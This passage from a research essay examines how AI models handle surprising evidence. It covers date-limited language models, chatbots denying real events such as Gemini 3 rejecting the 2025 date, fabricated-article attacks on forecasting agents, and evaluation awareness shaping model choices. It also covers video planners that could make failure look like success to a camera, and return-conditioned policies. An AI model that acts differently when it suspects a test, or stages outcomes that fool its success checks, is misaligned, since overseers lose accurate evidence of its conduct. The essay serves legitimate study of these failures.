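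| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Earlier events recalled, strict (lenient) | Later events recalled, strict (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best version on the strict score | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

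The low figures in the last column are most informative for talkie. TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 recalled so few of the events they should have known that they might also have failed to recall later events, even if those had leaked into their training data.

Some later text still got into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated the whole series by its first volume, so the later volumes passed the date filter. Levine and colleagues describe similar problems with misdated documents and with modern introductions to old books. One version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Modern AI systems that transcribe scans of old pages also sometimes insert modern facts.

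The same difficulty affects a proposal to train on recent text after removing everything written by AI. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn never to predict an AI author. A few AI-written documents that escaped the filter would contradict that rule, and a manipulator could get around it by persuading people to write what it wanted.

Date limits also make models less capable, mainly because old text is scarce and hard to transcribe. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie did worse on average than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, although removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Modern models can be better even at describing the past. According to *Chronologic* (2026),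 recent reasoning models score above 90% on tests of historical knowledge and of filling in missing words, while talkie struggles to fill in the missing words.

A recent training cutoff reduces a model's capability less than an early one. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens each, with a different cutoff for every year from 2013 to 2024. After further training to follow instructions, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% on standard tests and the 2024 model 41.8%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar series starting in 1999 and acknowledges that such models will do worse than contemporary ones.

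The DatedGPT series also shows why it matters to remove later text instead of asking a model to ignore it. Yan and colleagues had models judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. Without being asked to use hindsight, models whose training text covered the period predicted the next day's returns better than models that had seen only earlier text. The extra signal corresponded to 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation.

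The results most relevant to faked records are measurements of surprise, meaning how improbable a text is under a model. Levine and colleagues used talkie to calculate the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for other historical models but not for a modern one. Small differences matter because an increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about 1,000 times less probable.

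Part of the rise may come from unfamiliar words, but a model that knows nothing after 1930 should also give later achievements a lower s. A date limit makes manipulators less likely, but it also makes real success less likely if the user asks for something far beyond the period, and older text also contains hoaxes and fiction. If a user showed talkie a report of a moon landing, the continuation would be unlikely to come from a manipulator, but it might well be in the style of Jules Verne. The surprise tests can't show whether this happens, because they measured only the probability of the descriptions, not how the models would explain them.

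## Chatbots shown evidence of surprising events

A chatbot is a language model that developers trained further to act as an assistant. Users can show it a surprising record and ask how it interprets the record, which the surprise measurements on talkie could not show. Chatbots sometimes conclude that real records are fake, but it is harder to tell whether they weigh possible causes or follow habits learned in assistant training.

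### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it assumed the year was still 2024. When Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini 3 called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

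In a post on X quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". He eventually noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, then accepted the date and apologised.

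Gemini 3 may have made a correct inference from a bad prior. Its response looks like what the argument about faked records predicts for a model that gave 2025 a very low probability. That probability should have been higher, because developers release models months after the training data end, and people use them long after that. A model should therefore give a high probability to the date being later than anything in its data. Suppose that one user in 100 would forge such evidence. A model that gave the true date a prior probability of 0.1% would then put the probability of forgery at about 91%, while a model that gave it 60% would put it at less than 2%.

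The model's change of mind also fits the rule that agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when they are independent. All the earlier evidence came through Karpathy, whereas the model's own search was more like an independent witness. But developers also want chatbots to rely on their search tools, and a model that had simply learned to do so would have changed its mind just as quickly.

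The "dead giveaways" that Gemini 3 picked out are harder to explain as good inference, because the images showed real news and so these details can't have been signs of forgery. It seems to have concluded that the images were fake and then found reasons. A chatbot's stated reasons for suspecting a fake are therefore poor evidence of what led it to suspect one.

Users had similar trouble with an earlier model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes sharing a security camera picture, to which the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually persuaded it that the pictures came from the future. Time travel is a much worse explanation than an out-of-date model, though the model may only have been responding to what looked like a game.

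A chatbot may doubt surprising events even when it can search for evidence of them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, an essay from February 2026, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, it wrote that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it wrote that the system clock might be wrong, that the user might want predictions, or that the setting might be fictional.

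A text predictor would also give some weight to satire, fiction and simulation as explanations for an improbable paper. Gemini 3 Pro gave them too much weight, but the essay reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer by treating the search results as the premise of a hypothetical. The answers alone would not have shown that the model had treated the records behind them as doubtful.

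One reader of the essay wondered whether the chatbots' doubts were a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which attackers plant text that misleads a model about its situation. Another suggested telling models during training that their knowledge will be months out of date when people use them. This would correct the models' prior without changing how they reason from evidence.

### Denying real events

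In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why this had happened. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, according to its account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Gemini did not.

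A question from one user is weak evidence of an invasion. A model with no recent information might reasonably think that the user had fallen for a rumour, but this wouldn't justify a flat denial, because even if nine in ten such questions rested on false rumours, the tenth would be about a real event. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) points out that these products can answer questions about current news but may not be optimised for it. The differences between the four chatbots may therefore depend more on when each one searches than on how each model weighs evidence.

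Improbability plays a clearer part in an example from *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026). A language model classified a genuine video of a construction accident as fake on the grounds that a steel reinforcing bar impaling someone was "highly improbable". Similar scepticism gave the right answer for a clip supposedly showing an asteroid hitting the Moon. Searches for confirmation of the accident found nothing, and the system treated this as a sign of fabrication, although English-language news often misses local accidents in other countries. In terms of the formula, the system overestimated r, the chance that a real event leaves the expected record.

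Some chatbots also mislabel real news as fake more often on some subjects than on others. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models on real articles from a single dataset. The share of articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and for GPT-5.2 it was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

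Writing style explains little of this, because rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news had only small and inconsistent effects. In a sample of the errors, Lai found models treating claims about private life as impossible to verify, and entertainment journalism as weaker evidence. A higher f for gossip might be sensible, since some of it is invented, but DeepSeek-V3.2 made about half as many of these mistakes when the prompt described it as a fact-checker of entertainment news, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fakes.

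### Judging an article and relying on it

A model that rejects true news may also accept false news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested for both failures in AI systems that look up news and then forecast share prices or the outcomes of political, economic and sporting events. The news was more recent than the models' training data. For each question, a separate AI model wrote a news-agency-style article about an invented event.

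In one test, Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages, one at a time, a fifth of them fabricated and the rest genuine. They gave the models the date and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The last column of the table shows the first percentage divided by the second, which is the factor by which a "yes" should raise the odds that a passage is fabricated.

| Model | "Yes" to fabricated passages | "Yes" to genuine passages | Factor |
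|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |

Together the models flagged 98% of the fabrications but also 46% of the genuine news. Only about a third of the flagged passages were fabricated. In an ordinary news archive, where fabrications are much rarer, almost every flagged passage would be genuine. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged passages most readily, and its flags were the least informative about whether a passage was fabricated.

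The genuine passages came from ordinary news coverage, so a report doesn't have to be startling for a model to treat it as suspect. The model may do so just because it can't check the report. The question may also have contributed, because people who ask whether an article is fabricated are more likely than others to have a fabricated one.

The models did much better at comparing passages. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. This suggests they can rank fakes as more suspect than genuine reports but start from far too high an estimate of f. The models may have relied partly on style, since an AI wrote the fabrications, although the researchers had screened the articles for stylistic signs of AI writing.

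The models rarely expressed these doubts when they had to make a forecast. When a fabricated article was placed first among five passages, three of the models reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the article. Simply running a forecast again reversed 17%. In a standard version of the system, the models cited the invented event as the reason for the forecast in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%.

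Systems that searched more found the fabricated article more often. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems in which several AI agents search for news separately. They found the article in about nine runs out of ten, compared with one in six for a system that searched once. One of the two also has a supervising model that reads the agents' forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But it could replace the average of the agents' forecasts only when it was highly confident, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs.

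Following the article can be reasonable. The invented events were plausible, and most agency reports are true, so a careful predictor would believe most articles of this kind. A genuine article in the same position changed fewer decisions, 22% compared with 64%, but nobody had written it to bear on the question. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence of error. A predictor that conditioned on the article properly would use the same probability of fakery to judge the article and to forecast from it, but these models treated the article as fabricated in the first task and as fact in the second.

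Zhang and Stadie also tried having a model remove suspicious passages before the forecast. This stopped the simple attack but missed a genuine article with one altered figure. The filter catches an invented event more easily than a small falsehood in a true report. Combining it with a second defence, which splits the archive among separate runs, changed 29% of decisions even when there was no attack and discarded 39% of the genuine news.

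A chatbot can also use a claim without vouching for it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a collection of about 10,000 false facts. Some contradict common knowledge, and others concern events after the model's training data, about which it has no earlier belief. When the original version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with one of these facts, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. Such an answer describes the record without asserting that the event happened. If Gemini 3 had answered Karpathy this way, it would have been right whatever the year was.

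### Suspecting a test

Test scenarios consist of staged records. For example, an AI agent may read emails about a fraud that nobody committed, in a company that doesn't exist. A more contrived scenario is more likely to be a test, so a model that infers the causes of what it reads should assign a higher probability to that explanation.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

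A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and in these runs the suspicion was correct. The figure would be better evidence about inference if we knew how often the model has the same thought during real work. The four models that judged news passages looked like excellent detectors until Zhang and Stadie counted their false alarms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, examining both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can.

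Chatbots sometimes wrongly suspect that what they are shown is fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments following a security incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people affected by its actions were simulated.

Anthropic has measured something closer to the effect of suspicion on behaviour. An AI investigator examined transcripts of automated audits using tools for reading a model's internal workings, and a judge scored how far the model treated each situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that treating the situation as a test shaped a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the wording of the results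 leaves the true frequency unclear and that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 96%, which counts thoughts about a test whether or not they affected anything.

### Assistant training and text prediction

None of these results isolates the inference on which the argument about faked records depends. Developers train chatbots to resist misinformation and manipulation, and a model could learn from this to answer startling claims sceptically without considering where they came from. A model trained on many artificial scenarios could similarly learn to suspect that it is being tested. The erratic verdicts of text-davinci-002 on future-dated newspaper articles have the same weakness, because OpenAI had fine-tuned that model too.

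Base models would give cleaner evidence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect that text prediction alone teaches a model to track how reliable a document is. It uses news articles in which annotators labelled each event mentioned. Among the labels the annotators were certain of, 2.09% marked an event as false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.09%. One false event in an article therefore raises the chance that another is false from about 2.1% to 4.3%, so a model that uses the first to predict the second will be more accurate.

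The effect is modest, and the labels are an imperfect guide to fakery. They record how a text presents an event, so an accurate article that denies a rumour can also contain "false" events. The result concerns what a model can learn about one claim from others in the same document, and does not show whether a claim becomes more suspect as the event it reports becomes rarer.

A researcher could test whether a base model treats reports of rarer events as less reliable by giving it news reports in a fixed style, all dated after its training data. The model would assign probabilities to two follow-ups, one confirming the report and one retracting it. The retraction should become more likely relative to the confirmation as the events become rarer. Using the same follow-ups throughout would help separate this effect from a general preference for familiar wording.

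The events would need careful selection. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a two-stage check for a related experiment with a language model. The researchers first asked the model what it knew about a set of recent events, kept eight and excluded 12 that it knew about. They then gave the model 800 AI-generated false claims about the eight and asked what it based its verdicts on. For claims about the Paris Olympics or the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, it reported having no reliable basis more than half the time. For claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, it did so 17% of the time, because conspiracy theories about the forum were common before the model's training cutoff.

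Both stages depend on the model's reports about itself, which a base model isn't trained to give. A model with an early training cutoff, such as talkie, would avoid most of this difficulty, since almost everything after 1930 is new to it.

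## Video predictors asked to show a robot succeeding

A video predictor's footage is easier to test than a chatbot's opinion of a news report, because a robot can try to do what the footage shows.

Robotics researchers plan with video predictors in two ways. They can give the predictor a picture of the scene and a description of the finished task, have it generate footage of someone completing the task, and work out which movements would produce that footage. Or they can propose movements, have the predictor generate footage of the result, and judge from it whether the robot succeeded.

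A planner conditions on a record of success only if it generates video of the completed task. A planner that proposes movements is intervening, and it leaves the outcome to be predicted. With this second kind of planner, faked records become a danger only when someone searches for the movements with the best predicted footage, as in the vault example.

### From text-to-video planning to current systems

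*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner called UniPi. Given a picture and an instruction, UniPi generates a short video of the task. A small network called an inverse dynamics model then estimates the action that leads from each frame to the next. In a simulated task, a robot had to paint blocks and put them in the right place. With new instructions, UniPi succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 13% for the best alternative.

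Later planners control real robots. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate footage of a human hand doing the task, reconstruct the hand's motion in three dimensions and transfer it to a robot hand. Their robot swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts and opened a door in six out of ten, but opened a box in only two out of ten. The company 1X uses text-conditioned video generation to control its humanoid robot NEO. In *Entangle* (2026), a robot pushed a pen holder forward and gathered three pens by following a video from the video generator Seedance, with no human demonstration.

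Many current systems are world action models, which generate footage and robot actions together. *FLUX 3 Action* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) is an open-weight example with 7 billion parameters. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that can generate the video first, the actions first, or both jointly. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) found that existing world action models often predict the wrong motion in open-ended settings, which leads to wrong actions.

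*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted version of Google's video model Veo 2 to judge proposed robot movements. The model predicted what four cameras would show while a robot carried out the movements, and people marked each eight-second prediction as a success or a failure. The resulting ranking of eight versions of the robot's control program was accurate when compared with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

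### Three ways for failure to look like success

Suppose a user asks for footage of a robot clearing the cups off a table. The robot could push the cups behind a box, out of the camera's view. The camera would then record a table that looks empty, so the predicted footage would match the recording even though the cups are still there. A success check can wrongly pass for the same reason.

The footage might instead show the cups vanishing between two frames, an impossible step that the predictor generated to reach the ending it was given. Or it might show the gripper closing beside a cup and the cup rising anyway. A robot could make these movements, but they wouldn't lift a real cup. The predictor shows them succeeding because its training data contains so few failures.

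The argument about faked records predicts footage in which the camera is deceived. Even a perfect predictor would produce such footage, and more often as genuine success became rarer. Cups that vanish or rise untouched are ordinary modelling errors, at least if nobody edits the footage. The camera would never record them, so a better predictor would show them less often.

Most published tests measure these modelling errors, not whether a plan would make a real camera record a false success. The closest evidence on that comes from robots whose own success checks were wrong.

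### Impossible steps towards a fixed ending

Some video models accept a last frame as well as a first one and fill in the frames between. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, gave one such model, Wan 2.1, start and goal pictures from two simple simulations. In one, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The footage reached the goal because the researchers had fixed its last frame, but objects jumped or changed shape along the way. In the other, a navigation task, the agent sometimes appeared in two places at once.

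When Ziakas and colleagues extracted actions directly from the Push-T footage, as UniPi does, the agent failed all 50 attempts at the shortest version of the task. Their own method uses a second predictor, trained on what actions do in the simulation, to search for a sequence of states and actions. The sequence has to stay close to the footage and end near the goal, and each state has to follow from the one before. This raised the success rate to 56%. When they kept the states exactly as the footage showed them and searched only for actions, the success rate was 8%, which suggests that no actions could have carried out most of the generated plans.

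Planning with the second predictor and no footage did better, at 74%. The footage helped only after the researchers trained the video model on 100 demonstrations of the task, which raised the success rate to 80%. Both simulations look very different from ordinary video, which may have caused many of the errors. *Envision* (2025) reports that conditioning on a goal frame made plans more physically reliable, as we would expect when the goal is easy to reach and the frame mainly adds information.

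Chen and colleagues measured how often generated footage reaches the right ending in the wrong way. They collected 100 everyday tasks from outside participants, such as tearing tape, and had four models generate four videos of each. Annotators graded the videos. The last column of the table shows how many videos with a correct ending had a visible fault.

| Model | Correct ending | Also correct contact and plausible motion | Also no visible faults | Correct endings with a fault |
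|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Video Planner | 63.2% | 59.3% | 44.0% | 30% |
| Wan 2.1 | 47.0% | 39.3% | 20.5% | 56% |
| Hunyuan | 27.3% | 13.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2 | 11.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 79% |

Models that reached the right ending less often had a larger share of faulty videos among their apparent successes. Conditioning on recorded success could produce this pattern, because the faked share grows as success becomes rarer, but a simpler explanation is that weaker models are worse at both reaching the right ending and getting the physics right. Comparing easy and hard tasks within one model would be a better test.

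Several methods check a plan before the robot moves. *PhysV2A* (2026) rejects combinations of grasp and path that the robot's arm can't reach. *GenVid2Robot* (2026) applies rigid geometry to the generated motion, so that an object that changes shape on screen doesn't distort the robot's movements. *EVA* (2026) improves the video model itself, with rewards from an inverse dynamics model. The commands this model infers from footage with visual errors tend to fluctuate, so fluctuation is a sign of faulty footage. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) still calls systematic checking of physical consistency an open problem.

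None of these checks would reject a plan to push cups behind a box, because a robot can easily do that. They could even increase the share of accepted plans that are deceptive, since they remove plans that reach the required ending in impossible ways and leave the deceptive ones.

### Success predicted too often

Researchers measure over-predicted success by giving a model movements that should fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and scored how often the predicted footage showed the failure. Training DreamDojo, a 2-billion-parameter model, on mostly successful demonstrations raised its completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100.

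Across 12 model configurations, the failure score ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. A low score may not always mean that a model shows success. One of the two lowest scores belonged to a larger DreamDojo model that completed only 18% of tasks even with unspoiled movements. The test compares the footage for spoiled and unspoiled movements, so this model may have scored low because its footage hardly changed when the movements were spoiled.

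Yang and colleagues suggest that a model combines a strong expectation of success, based on the scene, with weaker evidence from the robot's movements. Suppose that 95% of the training clips of a scene end in success, which gives odds of 19 to 1. If the model treats a missed grasp as only four times as likely in a failed clip as in a successful one, the odds of success are still almost 5 to 1, and it will show the object rising about 83% of the time.

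The model may also have learned a real pattern in its training data. People demonstrating a task usually close the gripper only when the object is between its fingers, so in their footage a closing gripper is good evidence of a successful grasp. It is not evidence when a program closes the gripper at random. A model that still treats it as evidence makes the same mistake as the model in Ortega and colleagues' box game, which treated its own pick as an expert's.

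Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran altered movements in a simulator to find out which failed. They tested a released model that predicts a score for how well the task will go. On one group of tasks, the model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a score above 0.5. But its average score was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes, so it could barely distinguish them. On another group, only 2.5% of failures scored above 0.5, but almost no successes did either.

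The researchers then trained the model on altered movements together with their true outcomes. The share of failures scoring above 0.5 fell to 30%, compared with 80% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. The share of successes that the model wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a real robot arm that had to move a cup, independent raters thought 8 of 15 predictions for failing movements showed success before this training, and none did afterwards. But simulated robots using the retrained model were no better at their tasks.

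A predictor can become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered movement a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the model became less optimistic, but its average score for real successes also fell, to 0.147.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements instead of new robot failures. Annotators marked faults in generated footage, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, and the researchers trained a second model to recognise them. They then used that model's output to reward the video predictor for footage without such faults. In a test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

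Neither remedy would do much when the robot makes a failure look like a success on camera. True outcomes help only if the researchers learn them from a source the robot hasn't made misleading, and an annotator would find no fault to mark in footage of cups disappearing behind a box.

A lack of recorded failures plausibly causes video models to predict success too often, but other factors also matter. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a model that predicted successful grasps while the arm was still some distance from the object, probably because its training data had no failed grasps. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the WorldOracle test for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that generated realistic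 failures, such as stopping short of the target, after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations.

The Veo simulator erred in the other direction, predicting lower success rates than real robots achieved. Prediction errors can make an attempt that would succeed look like a failure, as well as the reverse. In one of the simulator's videos, a new object appeared from nowhere during a grasp.

Developers often report the correlation between predicted and real success rates, but a high correlation can hide a consistent bias. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across 18 control programs, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 across six. A predictor that overestimated every program's success rate by 20 percentage points would have a correlation of 1. It would rank the programs correctly but mislead anyone deciding whether the best one was safe to use.

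False successes matter more when a robot learns from predicted footage. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to unreliable predictions. Robots trained this way succeeded 63.7% of the time in simulation, compared with 56.8% for robots trained with an earlier method that also used predicted footage.

### When the robot's own success check is wrong

Robots often record whether they have completed a task, and developers may use these records to choose training data. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), Bedi examined attempts that a simulated two-armed robot had recorded as successes, many of which had failed. The robot's two tasks were transferring a cube and inserting a peg. Bedi slightly moved and turned the objects and varied their friction so that some attempts failed naturally.

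The robot's success check used only readings from its own body. Bedi determined the true outcomes from the objects' final positions in the simulator, which neither the check nor the detectors could access. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that the check had passed. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had failed.

Bedi then trained two kinds of detector to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the robot's arm joints, and the other used the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. The table's last column extrapolates the detectors' results on 150 test attempts to all 500.

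| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes kept | False share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint readings | 97% | 98% | 48% → 2.5% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% | 48% → 1.3% |
| Peg insertion | Joint readings | 65% | 81% | 32% → 17% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% | 32% → 2.8% |

The camera was most useful for peg insertion, because the arms can move almost normally even when the peg ends up beside its socket. The failed cube transfers, by contrast, changed the load on the arm. The camera also provided evidence that the robot's check hadn't used.

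The results for joint readings are probably better than a real robot would give, because Bedi added no sensor noise. Some of the differences that the detector relied on were about one part in a thousand, which noise on a real robot would hide. The peg-insertion result also depends on a scripted controller that knew the peg's true position. Bedi chose how much to disturb the objects, so the false shares don't estimate how often real robots make this mistake. The camera results come from attempts in which nothing was done to fool the camera.

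Selecting training footage with a success check conditions the whole dataset on recorded success. Suppose the check passes every real success and 5% of failures. About 5% of the selected footage will show failures if half of all attempts succeed, but about 49% will if only one attempt in 20 succeeds. In the second case, a predictor trained on this footage and asked for a recorded success should produce a video of a failure that passes the check about half the time, and this would be a correct prediction of the record.

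Chen and colleagues removed failed robot attempts from their training data so that the model would learn expert motion. Removing attempts that the robot correctly recorded as failures takes away examples that could teach a predictor what failure looks like, but doesn't change the ratio of false to real successes.

### Robot cameras and web video

A fixed camera above a robot's workbench has a short recording process. Its footage can mislead, for instance when the arm blocks the view or the picture freezes, but such faults are mostly accidental. This makes f low, and q is also low because an accidental fault will rarely show the exact ending the user requested. Both can be much higher if a search chooses the robot's movements by how the footage looks.

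On the web, the recording process includes everyone who stages, edits or generates footage. For example, a cook may put one dish into the oven and take out another made beforehand, or a clip played backwards may show a broken cup putting itself together. These practices raise f. They also raise q, because people usually stage or edit a video to show something working.

Suppose a robot has one chance in 10,000 of really untangling a cable in three seconds, and every success produces the requested footage. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

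| Source of footage | Chance of a fake (f) | Chance that a fake shows this ending (q) | Faked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot camera | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Web video | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | about 91% |

Editing also makes impossible steps harder to interpret. If a cup jumps from the table to a shelf between two frames, a predictor of robot footage has made an error, but a predictor of web video may have correctly predicted a cut.

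Developers can filter out some of this footage. Chen and colleagues took about 13% of their clips from a large web collection. They removed clips whose captions contained words such as "cartoon" or "video game", and kept only those with people visible at the beginning, middle and end. They also used Google's Gemini to check for detailed hand movements. An edited clip with an ordinary caption could still pass, although three-second clips leave little room for cuts. The filters also didn't change what their starting model, Wan 2.1, had already learned from other video.

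Starting with a frame from the robot's own camera should help, because it suggests that the rest of the footage came from the same camera. A very improbable final frame is evidence against this and makes editing more likely. Researchers could test whether predictors make this inference by keeping the first frame fixed and choosing final frames that are increasingly hard to reach. They would compare a predictor trained only on unedited robot footage with one also trained on web video. If sudden cuts became more common mainly in the output of the predictor trained on web video, that predictor would probably be inferring an edit. A similar rise in both would suggest instead that they predict difficult motion poorly.

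## Policies and programs selected by their recorded scores

Researchers use scores to select computer programs and policies (rules for choosing actions). A score is a simpler record than a video, and researchers can often find out what produced it. A high score can mislead them if the agent was lucky, because the score is correct but the same actions will usually earn less next time. The score can also be wrong, either because of a measurement error or because the agent cheated. A lucky score isn't faked, but conditioning on a high score selects for luck in the same way that it selects for faked records.

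### Asking for a high score

Some agents choose their actions by prediction. Developers collect recorded attempts at a task, each with its *return*, the total reward it earned. They train a model to predict the next action from the return and what has happened so far. To use the model, they enter a high return and carry out the action it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which appeared in 2021. It estimates what an agent that ended up with the entered return probably did, which may not be the best way to get that return.

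Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the difference with a small gamble. An agent has three possible actions, and the training data contain each of them equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, and it never pays exactly 1. In 600 recorded attempts, the safe action therefore produces 200 returns of 1 and the first gamble produces 100. A model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time, and earns on average

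(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

Every score in these data is correct, but selecting returns of 1 removes all the attempts in which the gamble lost, so the gamble appears to win every time. More data would not correct this, because it would add lucky wins in the same proportion. Paster and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million recorded steps didn't improve the return-conditioned model.

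Asking a model for a higher return can make it choose a worse action. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always yields 10, and another yields 100 one time in 100 and otherwise nothing. A model asked for 10 takes the safe action, but a model asked for 100 always takes the risky one, because only that action has ever yielded 100, and its average return is 1.

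The model's choice also depends on the prior, which is how often each action appears in the record. Suppose one slot machine pays nine times in ten but accounts for only a tenth of the recorded plays, while another pays one time in ten and accounts for the rest. In 1,000 plays, the good machine produces 90 wins from 100 plays and the poor one produces 90 wins from 900. A model conditioned on a win will therefore choose each machine half the time.

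### Conditioning only on what the actions control

Paster and colleagues prove which targets a model of this kind can reliably reach, assuming that it has learned the data perfectly. The target must carry no information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. If h is the history up to and including the latest action, and z is the target, this means that

P(next state | h, z) = P(next state | h).

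A target return of 1 breaks this condition because it implies that if the agent gambled, it won. The target "an attempt that used the safe action" satisfies the condition.

Their method, ESPER, learns suitable targets by sorting the recorded attempts into groups. A second model predicts the environment's next state, and ESPER adjusts the groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't improve the prediction. It then replaces each attempt's own return with the average for its group, so a lucky gamble gets the same low target as an unlucky one. In the three-action gamble, ESPER earned the maximum of 1, while the Decision Transformer earned −0.02 even with the best choice of target. In 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer 57%. An established method that estimates the value of each action won 70%.

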